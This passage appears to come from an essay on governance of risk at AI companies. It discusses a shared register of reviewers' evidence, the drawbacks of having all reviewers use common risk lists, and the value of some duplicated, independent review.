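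A shared register would make such gaps easier to see. For each claim, it would list the reviewer, the evidence they examined, and whether they checked it themselves or relied on someone else. The chief audit executive is the natural person to keep it, since internal audit standards already require them to coordinate with other reviewers and consider relying on their work. If four reviewers relied on the same test and nobody reran it, the register would show that all four opinions depended on one person's work.

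Schuett would go further and have reviewers use the same terms, lists of risks and threat models, and combine their reports where appropriate. Common terms would help, and combining reports would spare the board from reading seven of them. But reviewers who all start from the same list of risks will tend to miss the same risks, which removes much of the reason for having several reviewers. The board could instead receive one short summary with the separate opinions attached.

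Some duplication is worthwhile. Schuett thinks that companies facing catastrophic risks should accept too much coverage rather than leave gaps. In the cyber case, most of the argument depends on whether the exercises predict real attacks, so the company could ask two specialists to assess that claim, without telling either about the other until both have written down their answers.
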